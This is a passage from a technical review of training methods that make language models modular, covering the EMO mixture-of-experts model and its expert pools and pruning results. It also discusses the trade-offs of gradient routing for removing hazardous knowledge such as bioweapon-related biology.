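Wang and colleagues changed the training so that experts would specialise by subject, without labelling any text by subject. Their model, EMO, has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, and a token uses eight of them. During training, the router selects a pool of experts for a whole document by averaging its scores for each expert over all the tokens. It then picks each token's experts from that pool. The pool's size varies randomly between documents, so that the model learns to work with groups of different sizes.

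Tokens in a document usually share a subject, so experts that often appear in the same pool come to specialise in similar subjects. After training on a trillion tokens, groups of tokens that used similar experts had themes such as health, news reporting and American politics.

The team then tested whether a group of experts could handle a subject on its own. They used a few example questions to choose the most relevant experts in each layer and discarded the rest. With a quarter of the experts left, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point in EMO and 10 points in the standard model. With an eighth left, it fell by about 3 and 15 points. As the groups shrank, randomly selected experts soon did no better than guessing.

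This is strong evidence that the chosen groups are sufficient, which is what matters to someone who wants to run a smaller model for one subject. It does not show that the groups are necessary. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off the experts for gambling or hazardous biology in some applications, but this would work only if the remaining experts could not do the same job.

The complete model performed close to a standard one, and Wang and colleagues say that the two match, but it scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four of the five sets of benchmarks they report. On school mathematics, for example, it scored 12.0% and the standard model 13.9%. On the fifth set, a broad exam, the complete model scored 0.4 points higher. Each model was trained only once at this scale, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the new method.

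EMO also ran a first test of whether a built-in module can be trained separately. It fine-tuned a group of 32 experts on its own, then put the group back into the full model. The full model improved, but it did not do as well as the 32 experts alone. Fine-tuning a random group of 32 experts and putting it back would show whether the choice of module helped, as with ordinary models.

### The costs of deciding in advance

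Built-in modules are easier to act on than modules found after training, but the developer has to choose them before knowing what the model will be used for. A developer who reserved weights for biology and later wanted to remove knowledge of hacking would have to train another model or use an unlearning method.

Using labels to choose the modules takes more work. Absorption reduces the number of labels needed, and the brain-inspired experts needed only a few thousand examples, but somebody still has to define each skill. EMO avoids this by using document boundaries, but the developer has less control over which modules form. Document boundaries also favour subjects over skills that many subjects share. In ordinary mixture-of-experts models, *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (2025) found experts involved in reasoning that were useful across several sciences. Grouping experts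 by document would not obviously give such a skill its own module.

Some skills may be impossible to separate cleanly wherever the developer puts them. Cloud and colleagues note that much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Deleting a module that contained all of this knowledge would also remove useful biology, while deleting a narrower one would leave ordinary biology from which the model might work out the rest. The 38% penalty on subjects related to biology illustrates this trade-off, since even leaving the biology articles out of the training data caused a 7% penalty.

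Cloud and colleagues also found that their results were sensitive to the choice of data, weights and mask values. Each new attempt can require training a model from scratch, which is affordable with 254 million parameters but not with hundreds of billions. If the 5% penalty on general subjects held at that scale, it would also waste a twentieth of a very expensive training run.

Developers have more limited options for models that already exist. Gradient routing and selective gradient masking, as tested here, have to be in place while the model learns the skill. The brain-inspired models show that a developer can add experts to a finished model, but this requires copying its layers and training all of them further. Wang and colleagues gave a finished standard model extra training with document pools. It showed signs of modularity but did less well than EMO, which was trained with the pools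 from the start.
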